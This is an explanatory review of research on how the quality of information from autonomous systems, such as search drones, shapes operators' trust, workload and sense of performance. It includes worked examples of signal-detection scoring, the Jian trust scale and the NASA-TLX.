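# How the quality of information from an autonomous system affects operators' trust, workload and sense of performance

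## Operators, autonomous systems and the information that passes between them

Supervisory control is the work left to a person when a machine does most of a task by itself. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Pilots do it when they use an autopilot, and rail signallers do it when software sets the routes for trains. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system and is responsible for the result.

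Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the operator's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Every task after programming depends on the information the system sends back. An operator whose drone is out of sight relies only on its pictures and messages to judge the ground, the drone and her own success. Researchers have studied how the quality of this information affects those judgements, mostly by asking operators how far they trust the system, how demanding they find the work and how well they think it went.

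In one example, an operator directs several drones over a park to search for missing people who may be injured. She marks areas to search, the drones fly over them and send back a picture of anything that might be a casualty, and she decides what the picture shows. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, built this task in a simulator and gave it to 120 people. Drone searches are already routine in some places. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 of them in 2025, according to Huse (2026), in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* ("These people use drones to find you"). Having one person fly several aircraft is newer. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated this.

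### Five ways for information to get better

Information quality means how sharp, timely, complete and correct the operator's information is. In the drone search, "better information" could mean any of these:

- Sharper images. A coat on the ground looks less like a fallen branch.
- Less delay. The same picture reaches the operator sooner after the drone took it.
- Fewer gaps. No frames drop out, and no drone goes silent behind a hill.
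- More correct judgements by the system. If software marks some pictures as "possible casualty", the marks are right more often. The share of cases it gets right is its reliability.
- More disclosure. The system shows why it marked a picture, or how confident the software is. Researchers call this transparency.

Improving one aspect of information quality can make another worse. Abioye and colleagues let half their participants request a sharper picture, but the operator then had to wait while a spare drone flew out from its base, photographed the spot and flew back. Sharper pictures also take longer to send over a weak radio link because the files are larger, and Abioye and colleagues point out that small, poor pictures may give an operator a usable overview with very little waiting. Information about the drones themselves takes time to read. A display of every drone's state and intentions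 may help an operator with three drones but overwhelm one with fifty.

The improvements also concern different things. A sharp picture is information about the ground, while a confidence figure is information about the software. This matters for trust because an operator who sees the ground more clearly has learned little about how well the drones search. A good camera makes the system more useful to her, so some extra trust is reasonable, but she would be mistaken to extend that trust to the search algorithm.

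### Raw data and advice

In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) use a scheme that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over any stage to varying degrees. For example, a camera acquires information and produces raw data. Software that labels the picture then analyses that data, and its output is advice.

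Experimenters can vary either the system's advice or the raw data it provides. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) draws on an experiment in which each participant steered four drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, but could access only one task at a time. A detector also examined the pictures and reported "danger" when it found a threat. The experimenters varied the quality of this advice by setting the detector's reliability at 70, 80 or 90%. In the drone search of Abioye and colleagues, the conditions differed in the raw data. Every participant faced the same 20 targets (12 casualties and 8 decoys), whether or not they could order sharper pictures.

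Good raw data can lead operators to neglect good advice. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people stopped using reliable aids whose few mistakes were obvious, such as missing a target in plain view. A sharper picture would put more targets in plain view, so the operator would catch more of the software's errors and might then neglect it, even if it is still right more often than she is.

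The word "reliable" is ambiguous when applied to advice. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) distinguish a system that does not break down from one that decides correctly, a quality they call competence. They observed experienced British rail signallers in four signalling centres working with software that sets routes from the timetable without indicating which route it will set next. Laboratory studies had generally found that reliability and competence mattered most for trust, but among these signallers, understanding of the automation had the strongest link to trust. One plausible reason is that safety-critical equipment with decades of service is already very reliable, so other factors separate the signallers who trust it from those who don't.

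### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense requires something to be at stake, so someone flying a toy drone round the garden may expect it to work but hardly needs to trust it.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, drawing on a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which is what the operator does with the system's output, is the behaviour at the end of this sequence. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself, but Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other factors that shape behaviour. An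 operator may trust a drone's detector and still not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators may also use automation they do not trust. Balfe and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer manage by hand.

Operators can also trust a system as a whole or trust its parts to different degrees. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capabilities of particular functions, as when an operator trusts the camera more than the detector because the camera is better. A questionnaire about "the system" cannot measure these differences. Researchers use the term trust calibration for a separate question, whether the amount of trust is justified.

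Compliance, a narrower term than reliance, means acting on an alarm or on a report that something is there. The term comes from research on warnings. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance from taking no precautions while the system gives no warning. Meyer calls this second response reliance, a narrower use of the word than the one above, but "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. In the drone search, the operator complies when she sends a rescue team to a spot that the software has marked, and she relies on silence when she leaves an unmarked field alone.

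People may keep complying with warnings that give them no useful information. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment.

### Workload and the two kinds of performance

Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task as the operator experiences it. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, most often the NASA-TLX. It differs from task density, which is the number of items an operator must handle in a given time and is set by the experimenter. Abioye and colleagues varied task density by giving each participant one scenario with 8 images and another with 12, with 8 minutes for each scenario. Two people facing the same 12 images may report quite different workloads.

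Information from an autonomous system can raise or lower operators' workload even when task density stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe a drone-control experiment in which participants reported more workload when the automation was not perfectly accurate, and took extra time to double-check it. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), by contrast, participants gave lower average workload ratings on all three factors measured when they sorted drone findings with an AI assistant than when they worked without one. They rated their trust only in the assisted condition, so the ratings can't show whether the assistant raised it.

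Perceived performance is the operator's own rating of how well the task went. It differs from trust, since an operator may think the search went well despite the drones. It also differs from confidence in a single decision, which experimenters often ask operators to rate after each picture. Measured performance is how well the task went according to recorded results such as accuracy, speed and errors.

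An operator's perceived and measured performance in a search might differ because she may learn of only some of her errors. If she mistakes a log for a person and sends a team to it, the team radios back, but if she dismisses a picture of an injured person, no one reports the error and she may never find out.

### Scoring the answers

Each decision about a picture has four possible outcomes. A hit is a casualty that the operator calls a casualty, and a miss is one that she dismisses. A false alarm is a log or an animal that she calls a casualty. A correct rejection is one that she rightly dismisses. Precision is the share of her "casualty" calls that are right, and recall is the share of the casualties that she finds:

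precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

The counts below are invented. Each operator judges 100 pictures, 50 of which show a casualty.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, blurred pictures | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Ben, blurred pictures | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75% | 90% |
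| Cleo, sharp pictures | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 90% |

Ann and Ben are each right 80 times out of 100. They have the same sensitivity, which is the ability to tell casualties from other things, but they differ in response bias. When unsure, Ann says "no casualty" and Ben says "casualty". Cleo has higher sensitivity than either of them because of her pictures.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, measures each. Both measures use the hit rate (hits as a share of casualties) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of non-casualties), converted to z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity (d′) is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Bias (c) is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. Ann and Ben both have a d′ of 1.81, but c is +0.38 for Ann and −0.38 for Ben. Cleo has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero.

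Whether a system should risk more false alarms or more misses depends on the rescue. Abioye and colleagues call misses fatal, but say false alarms are also dangerous when rescue teams are scarce, because a team sent to investigate a log is unavailable to rescue an actual person.

Precision falls when casualties are rare, even if the operator's skill stays the same. If only 10 of Cleo's 100 pictures showed a casualty, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give her 9 hits and 9 false alarms, and her precision would drop from 90% to 50%. Recall depends on whether pictures that nobody judges are counted. Suppose Cleo's sharp pictures arrive so slowly that she judges only 60 of the original 100. Those 60 show 30 casualties, and she finds 27. Her recall is 90% of the casualties she looked at, but 54% of all the casualties in the park.

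The same counts apply to a system's advice, so its judgements can become more correct in two ways, through fewer false alarms or fewer misses. Chen and colleagues report experiments in which frequent false alarms made operators less willing to comply, while frequent misses made them watch the raw data more closely, to the detriment of their other tasks.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested whether compliance with an alarm and reliance on its absence are independent. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In some blocks, a red cue (target present) or a green cue (no target) appeared two seconds before each picture. The experimenters varied how often each colour was right, and measured compliance with red and reliance on green by how far the cues shifted a student's bias c from its level without cues.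 Making the green cue right 95% of the time instead of 75% did not detectably change compliance with the red cue. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. They did rely on green when the red cue was right 95% of the time. False alarms therefore weakened reliance, which in theory should depend only on how often the green cue is right. With only 15 students in each condition, the failure to detect an effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the effect on reliance.

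The students also did worse than the cues alone would have done. With the better cues, following the colours blindly would have given a d′ of 3.03. The students, who also saw the pictures, reached 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. They gave the cues too little weight even though they had feedback after every picture.

An operator can have excellent information and use it badly, and her own account of the task may not reveal this. Researchers who vary information quality therefore need to find out how better information affects operators' ratings of trust, workload and performance, and whether those ratings agree with the recorded results.

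## Measuring trust with a questionnaire

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. They most often use the Jian scale, which has twelve statements about a system that respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, published two years before the scale appeared in a journal, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) explained how they built it. Earlier questionnaires were based on theories of what trust consists of, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word.

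### From words to statements

Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was consistent with trust, contrary to it or unrelated to it. The students also described trust and distrust in their own words, which supplied more vocabulary. The researchers then removed words that most of the students called irrelevant and words that the students disagreed about, leaving 96.

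Next, 120 people rated how closely each of these words relates to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. For automated systems, the words' average trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one scale could measure both.

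Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 words most strongly linked to trust or distrust. Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, and wrote one statement for each of the twelve groups that came from judgements about automated systems. "Lie", "phony" and "cheat" fell into the group behind "The system is deceptive". Some groups were odder, such as the one behind "The system is reliable", which also included "friendship" and "love". "Familiarity" resembled no other word, so it got its own statement.

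Nobody in these studies used the twelve statements to rate a system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by letting a system or an information source get worse and checking whether people both use it less and rate it lower.

### Scoring one operator

In this invented example, an operator called Dina fills in the scale after a drone search. The first five statements express distrust, so a high answer indicates less trust in the system. Researchers usually reverse these answers by subtracting each from 8, so a 1 becomes a 7 and a 5 becomes a 3. The 1998 report does not include this rule, but it follows from treating distrust as the opposite of trust.

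| Statement | Dina's answer | Scored as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The system is deceptive | 1 | 7 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | 4 | 4 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 5 | 3 |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 2 | 6 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
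| 8. The system has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 5 | 5 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 2 | 2 |

The 12 scored answers add up to 57, an average of 4.75, which is a little above the midpoint of 4. Some researchers report the total instead, which can run from 12 to 84. Researchers who think trust and distrust are separate leave the first five answers as they are and report two averages, which for Dina would be 4.29 for trust (30 / 7) and 2.60 for distrust (13 / 5). Her low answer on familiarity lowers the trust average, although being new to a system doesn't mean she is criticizing it.

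### One dimension or two

A single score loses no information if trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, because whatever raises one lowers the other. If they are separate, a person can have a lot of both or very little of either, and a single score can't show this. For example, someone who knows nothing about a system might answer 1 to all twelve statements, which averages 3.5 once the distrust answers are reversed. Someone who gives every trust statement a 3, and whose answers to the distrust statements average 3.8, also scores 3.5 but has real doubts.

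In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user with both high trust and high distrust, who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This example doesn't really need separate dimensions for trust and distrust, because the user may just have high trust in one function and low trust in the other. A single scale would capture that if the researcher asked about each function separately.

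The main evidence in the dispute comes from factor analysis, a method of finding a small number of underlying variables that would explain which answers rise and fall together. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify a model in advance and measure how closely the correlations it implies match the observed ones. Two common measures of fit are the RMSEA, which should be below 0.06, and the CFI, which should be at least 0.95.

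Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test. They recruited 1,485 US residents online and showed each of them two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each participant saw one system behave well and the other badly. Either the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot got basic facts wrong. Participants filled in the scale after each video, producing 2,970 questionnaires. A model with one factor fitted poorly (RMSEA 0.157, CFI 0.887). A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better (0.103 and 0.952), though its RMSEA was still well above the target. The trust and distrust averages correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust and never to combine them.

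In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in six US Army Research Laboratory experiments. Their exploratory analysis, which did not fix the number of factors in advance, produced two factors, trust and distrust. After they reversed the distrust answers, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when they kept only each person's first questionnaire.

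Before the analysis, the researchers discarded questionnaires that gave much the same answer to most of the trust and distrust statements, because they considered such answers contradictory. Careless people answer like that, but so would someone who both trusts and distrusts the system, or who has no opinion yet. This step may therefore have removed some of the people the dispute is about.

Wright and colleagues also rescored an experiment in which 20 people worked with an agent that disclosed more or less of its reasoning. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in missing reasoning themselves than when the agent showed its reasoning and what it had inferred from their input. With separate scores for trust and distrust, the drop in trust (from 5.16 to 4.50) was just short of significance, and the rise in distrust (from 2.14 to 2.55) was not significant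 either. Wright and colleagues argue that two scores are better because trust and distrust changed differently across the conditions. However, trust fell as distrust rose, which would also be expected if they were opposite ends of one scale. The participants' estimates of the agent's reliability support two scores better, since they correlated with trust in all four conditions but with distrust in only one, though this evidence is still weak with only 20 people.

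McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, reached a different practical conclusion and judged the average of all twelve answers a valid measure of trust. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The descriptions varied the system's performance in the first study and its integrity in the second. An exploratory analysis of the first study gave two factors. For the second, McGrath and colleagues compared two versions of a two-factor model, which differed only in the placement of "I am wary of the system", and did not report a one-factor model. They still considered the average valid because the answers were highly consistent with one another and because scores for the good and bad systems differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations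 in every application.

*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compares the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory. In that theory, people base their trust on what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). In four flight-simulator experiments, 129 students used an imperfect automated alarm. The students answered repeatedly, so the researchers used a multilevel model to separate differences between people from changes within one person. Trust and distrust again came out as separate factors, and the two scales were only weakly related. The Jian trust factor predicted all three bases of trust to a small or medium degree, while the distrust factor predicted none of them. In one of the four experiments, a heavier task load lowered trust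 on the theory-based scale but not on the Jian scale. The choice of questionnaire can therefore affect whether researchers find an effect on trust.

### Why the studies disagree

All four analyses found two groups of answers, contrary to Jian and colleagues' conclusion. The main reason for the difference is that the two correlations describe different things. The −0.95 is a correlation across words. If one group of people linked a word such as "loyalty" closely to trust, a different group tended to place it far from distrust. The −0.70 is a correlation across people's ratings of particular systems. People can agree that "happy" and "sad" are opposites and still report feeling some of each on the same day. Jian and colleagues also averaged each word's ratings over many people, which removes much of the noise that weakens a correlation between individual answers.

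McGrath and colleagues differ from Scharowski and colleagues mostly over what should count as a good scale. The former lean on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, which was 0.94 for the twelve answers. For k statements with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twelve statements with an average correlation of 0.57 give an alpha of 0.94. The average can be that high even if the statements form two groups, with correlations of 0.70 within each group and only 0.46 between them. A high alpha is therefore compatible with two factors and doesn't show whether they should be combined.

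Recommendations about individual statements also differ. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the large online study, advised dropping statements 4 and 12. Statement 4, "I am wary of the system", was related about equally to both factors, and statement 12, on familiarity, had little in common with the rest. The 2025 version uses the same data but keeps all twelve statements. The preprint relied on an exploratory analysis with cut-offs for weak statements, while the final version tested a two-factor model from earlier research. The RMSEA hardly differed (0.110 without the two statements, 0.103 with them). McGrath and colleagues also found that wariness was related to both factors, which makes sense, since a careful operator may be wary of a system she trusts.

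The two factors may come from the wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people often respond a little differently to the two kinds. Both Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. But a tendency to give high answers to everything would produce the same imbalance, because it would strengthen the positive correlation and weaken the negative one.

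Other studies don't resolve this. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also found two factors, in samples of 310 and 508 adults, but a translation keeps the same mix of positive and negative statements. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a newer scale with separate trust and distrust parts, which correlated with each other at −0.79. Their correlations with the Jian scale were nearly equal in strength and opposite in sign (0.67 and −0.66), as expected if trust and distrust are opposites.

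It is well established that answers to the Jian scale fall into two groups, but much less certain that people hold two separate attitudes. Experimenters can leave this question open by reporting average trust and average distrust alongside any combined score. The choice of score makes little difference for large effects. In the online study, average trust was 4.57 when the chatbot gave right answers and 2.00 when it gave wrong ones, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81 respectively. For small effects, the choice can determine whether a result is significant, as it did in the 20-person experiment.

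### The three-item short form

Rating twelve statements takes time, so researchers usually give the scale only at the end of a task or block. To measure trust more often, McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to statements 6, 10 and 11, which cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. Dina would score 5.0 on these three.

Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, tested the short form. Each participant read about an AI assistant that was either more or less trustworthy, then answered either the full scale or the short form. The assistants differed in performance in one study and in integrity in the other. In both studies, participants reported significantly higher trust in the more trustworthy assistant, whichever form they answered. The short form detected the difference in integrity even though none of its statements mentions integrity.

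Both forms also predicted whether people intended to rely on the assistant. In the performance study, the standardised coefficient for trust was 0.75 with the short form and 0.83 with the full scale, after controlling for age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust people and machines, and which description the participant had read. In the integrity study, the short form predicted intentions better than the full scale. One reason is that McGrath and colleagues chose its three statements partly for their correlation with intended use in the first two studies, although they tested them on new participants.

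The short form suits an experimenter who wants to track trust from one picture or trial to the next. It contains no distrust statements, so no scores need to be reversed, but it can't distinguish an operator who distrusts the system from one who is undecided.

### Dropped items, new wording and missing ranges

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, often by replacing "the system" with a more specific name. A more specific name can help, since a drone operator may not know whether "the system" means the camera, the detector or the whole swarm. But the name also affects how people judge a technology, and few researchers check whether the altered questionnaire still works as before.

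Dropping statements changes the score even when the respondent's opinion stays the same. Dina averages 4.75 on all twelve statements, 5.0 on the short form and 5.2 without statements 4 and 12. Her twelve-statement average would be 3.58 if a researcher forgot to reverse the distrust answers. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, many users of an older four-item scale kept only the direct question about trust. With only one answer, researchers cannot check whether a respondent answers consistently.

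A trust score can be impossible to interpret if its scoring range isn't reported. A score of 40 is an average of 5.7 per statement if it is the total of seven statements, as in the version used with the drone swarm, but 3.3 if it is the total of twelve. These problems make comparisons between experiments unreliable, along with claims that trust was "high" or "low", but they mostly don't affect comparisons between conditions within one experiment, because everyone answered the same statements.

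### Ratings and reliance

In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. This link is strong, but both trust and intentions were measured by participants' own ratings. Participants had only read about the system, and they rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" just after rating their trust, on a similar seven-point scale. McGrath and colleagues note that people do not always act on their intentions, and recommend further tests with actual behaviour.

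None of the four validation studies ran the test that Jian and colleagues proposed in 1998. Scharowski and colleagues showed people videos, and the two reanalyses of simulator data compared trust ratings with other ratings. An experimenter therefore can't use these studies to predict how much less an operator will use a drone's detector if the operator's trust score falls by one point.

How closely a trust rating matches reliance probably depends on the situation. Suppose Dina has plenty of time and checks every picture the software marks as a possible casualty. If the pictures then arrive twice as fast, she may start accepting the marks unchecked while her trust rating stays at 4.75. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would see no change, and one who recorded only her decisions might wrongly conclude that she had come to trust the software more. To measure reliance, the researcher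 has to record how often Dina accepts the software's marks and how often she changes her own answer after seeing one.

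## Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is the usual questionnaire for measuring workload. Sandra Hart and colleagues developed it at NASA in the 1980s, originally for aviation. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* compares its spread with that of rival questionnaires, many of which were short-lived.

### Six ratings and fifteen choices

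The operator first rates six aspects of the task, called subscales. These are the questions in shortened form:

| Subscale | Question | Left end | Right end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, looking and searching did the task require? | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and other activity did it require? | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel from the pace of the task? | Low | High |
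| Performance | How successful were you in reaching the goals, and how satisfied are you with that? | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to reach your level of performance? | Low | High |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed did you feel? | Low | High |

The operator answers each question by marking a point on a line divided into 20 equal intervals, and the researcher converts the mark to a number from 0 (left end) to 100 (right end).

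The second part of the procedure gives each subscale a weight. Six subscales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the operator chooses the one that contributed more to her workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times she chose it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights always add up to 15. The two scores are:

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

raw score = sum of the six ratings / 6

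Suppose Dina, the invented operator who rated her trust in the drones, also rates her workload after the search.

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,050 |

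Her weighted score is 1,050 / 15 = 70, and her raw score is 330 / 6 = 55. The raw score is lower mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters when someone searches by clicking on pictures, counts as much as every other scale. Real scores can differ by a similar amount. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), seven people completed the full procedure after reading a chart, and their scores averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without.

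Instructions for collecting the weights have varied. Under NASA's manual, researchers collect them after people have had some experience of the task, and ask what caused the workload in that task. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) instead describes collecting them at the start of a study, based on each person's own definition of workload.

Many researchers skip the weights. Hart found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores, and the raw score was sometimes more sensitive to differences between tasks, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. She concluded that "you can take your pick". The weights were meant to reduce differences between raters, but *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes this reduction to averaging several ratings, which the raw score also does.

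The fifteen choices are also a crude way of setting weights. Babaei and colleagues point out that anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the most important subscale gets exactly a third of the total and the least important gets nothing. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) used a method that allowed more extreme weights. At least one of their 20 fighter pilots gave mental demand 49% of the total.

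Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favour the full procedure because the weights show what people consider the source of their workload. It took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the ratings alone. When participants used the NASA-TLX to rate the questionnaire itself, median frustration was 70 for the full procedure and 40 for the ratings alone. Only 17 people completed these two versions, so the figures are rough.

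### Perceived performance is part of the workload score

On the performance subscale, operators rate how well they think the task went, and recorded results are not used in the score. It is the only subscale that runs from good to poor, so operators who think they did badly get a higher workload score.

Suppose a rescue team tells Dina that her last casualty call was right, so she rates her performance at 20 instead of 60. Her other five ratings stay the same. Her raw score falls from 55 to 48.3 and her weighted score from 70 to 62, although she found the search just as demanding, hurried and tiring as before.

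Because of this overlap, if sharper pictures make operators happier with their results, the workload score will fall even when the pictures don't make the work any easier. A correlation between workload scores and perceived performance is also partly built in, because the same answer contributes to both. A researcher who wants to relate the two can leave performance out of the workload score, which for Dina means averaging her other five ratings to get 54.

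How well people think they performed can affect their other answers too. The NASA manual notes that some people assume the workload must have been low if they performed well. Babaei and colleagues write that high workload harms performance and that failure, in turn, makes the work feel harder.

Performance ratings don't always rise and fall with the other NASA-TLX ratings. Mansikka and Virtanen analysed 711 sets of ratings that their pilots gave after simulated air combat. Ratings of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration tended to move together, while performance and effort formed a second group largely unrelated to the first. Two missions could therefore get the same overall score for different reasons, such as time pressure in one and a disappointing result in the other. In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022)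 tried replacing the performance question with one about the demands of monitoring one's own performance, and the frustration question with one about emotional demand.

The reversed direction causes mistakes as well. The manual warned that the order "has been confusing for some people", and *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) confirmed that it contributes to wrong responses. An operator who is fully satisfied with her search but marks the far right by mistake adds 100 points to the subscale and 16.7 to her raw score.

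### Whether the six ratings can be combined

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) conclude that both the weighted and the raw overall scores are meaningless, and that researchers should analyse the subscales separately. Their argument concerns levels of measurement, which determine what arithmetic makes sense for a set of numbers. Ordinal numbers show only which of two things is greater. Interval numbers also have equal steps, as with degrees Celsius, so averaging them makes sense. Bolton and colleagues found that the subscales can mostly be treated as interval when researchers analyse groups, but only as ordinal for one person.

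A simplified example with one operator and two subscales shows the problem. The operator rates both mental demand and frustration at 50 after one search, and rates them at 20 and 70 after another. The first search has the higher average, 50 against 45. But if her numbers show only order, the 70 could just as well be a 90, since both are above 50. The second search would then have the higher average, 55 against 50.

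Group averages avoid some of this difficulty because the steps within each subscale are roughly equal. But ten points of frustration may not represent as much workload as ten points of mental demand, and the raw score counts them equally. The weights don't solve this because they come from counting how often a participant chose each subscale, not from comparing the sizes of the steps.

The objection matters most when the subscales move in different directions. If all six of an operator's ratings are higher after one search than after another, any average of them will be higher too. But better information may well have mixed effects. If a sharper picture lowers Dina's mental demand from 80 to 60, and waiting for it raises her temporal demand from 75 to 95, her raw score stays at 55.

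Even a single overall score is hard to interpret as an amount of workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship between workload and its ratings is S-shaped, so equal steps in the rating don't represent equal steps in workload. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. They recommend statistical methods that rely on the order of the ratings or model the uneven steps.

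### Workload or difficulty

Another criticism is that people use the scale to report how difficult the task seemed instead of how much workload they experienced. These can differ, since an expert may recognise that a search is difficult but feel little strain. The wording makes the two easy to confuse, because the mental and physical demand questions both ask whether the task was "easy or demanding".

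In 2018, researchers tested this criticism with a simple spatial memory task. The NASA-TLX failed their test of construct validity, which is whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. They also found that participants interpreted each subscale differently, in no consistent pattern. The second result is more worrying for designers, because if "frustration" means different things to different operators, a designer can't assume that changing what she thinks causes it will lower the rating.

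One memory task can't settle the question for pilots or drone operators, and little of the scale's early development addressed it either. The *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database credits the scale with 5 of 13 recommended steps for developing a questionnaire. The missing steps include a test of how the questions group together and a measure of reliability. The rating is somewhat harsh because it is based on the 1986 manual, which was mainly a guide to using the scale and referred readers elsewhere for the validation research.

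### Problems in use

Babaei and colleagues examined how researchers used the questionnaire in a random sample of 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The papers used 22 different terms for what the scale measures, including "cognitive load", "task difficulty" and "effort". Fourteen described altered response scales, such as ones with 7 or 10 points. Only 14 specified the raw score and 2 the weighted score, so readers of most of the others had to guess which was used. The two scores can differ by 15 points, as Dina's do.

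Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the raw score could detect a harder task. In an online experiment, 98 people typed sentences with one key. The screen highlighted groups of letters in turn, and participants pressed the key when it highlighted the group they wanted. One group of participants had a second for each step and the other had half a second. The faster version required an average of 11.81 steps per character, compared with 5.64 for the slower one, which the researchers took as confirmation that it was harder. But its workload scores were slightly lower (48 against 52), and the difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

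This is weaker evidence against the scale than it appears. Each step in the faster version took half as long, so at those averages participants took about 5.9 seconds per character in the faster version and 5.6 in the slower one. Because the two groups typed at nearly the same speed, the faster version may not have been much more demanding. Each participant also tried only one version, so they had no reference point for their ratings, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment in which every operator tries both conditions is more likely to detect a difference.

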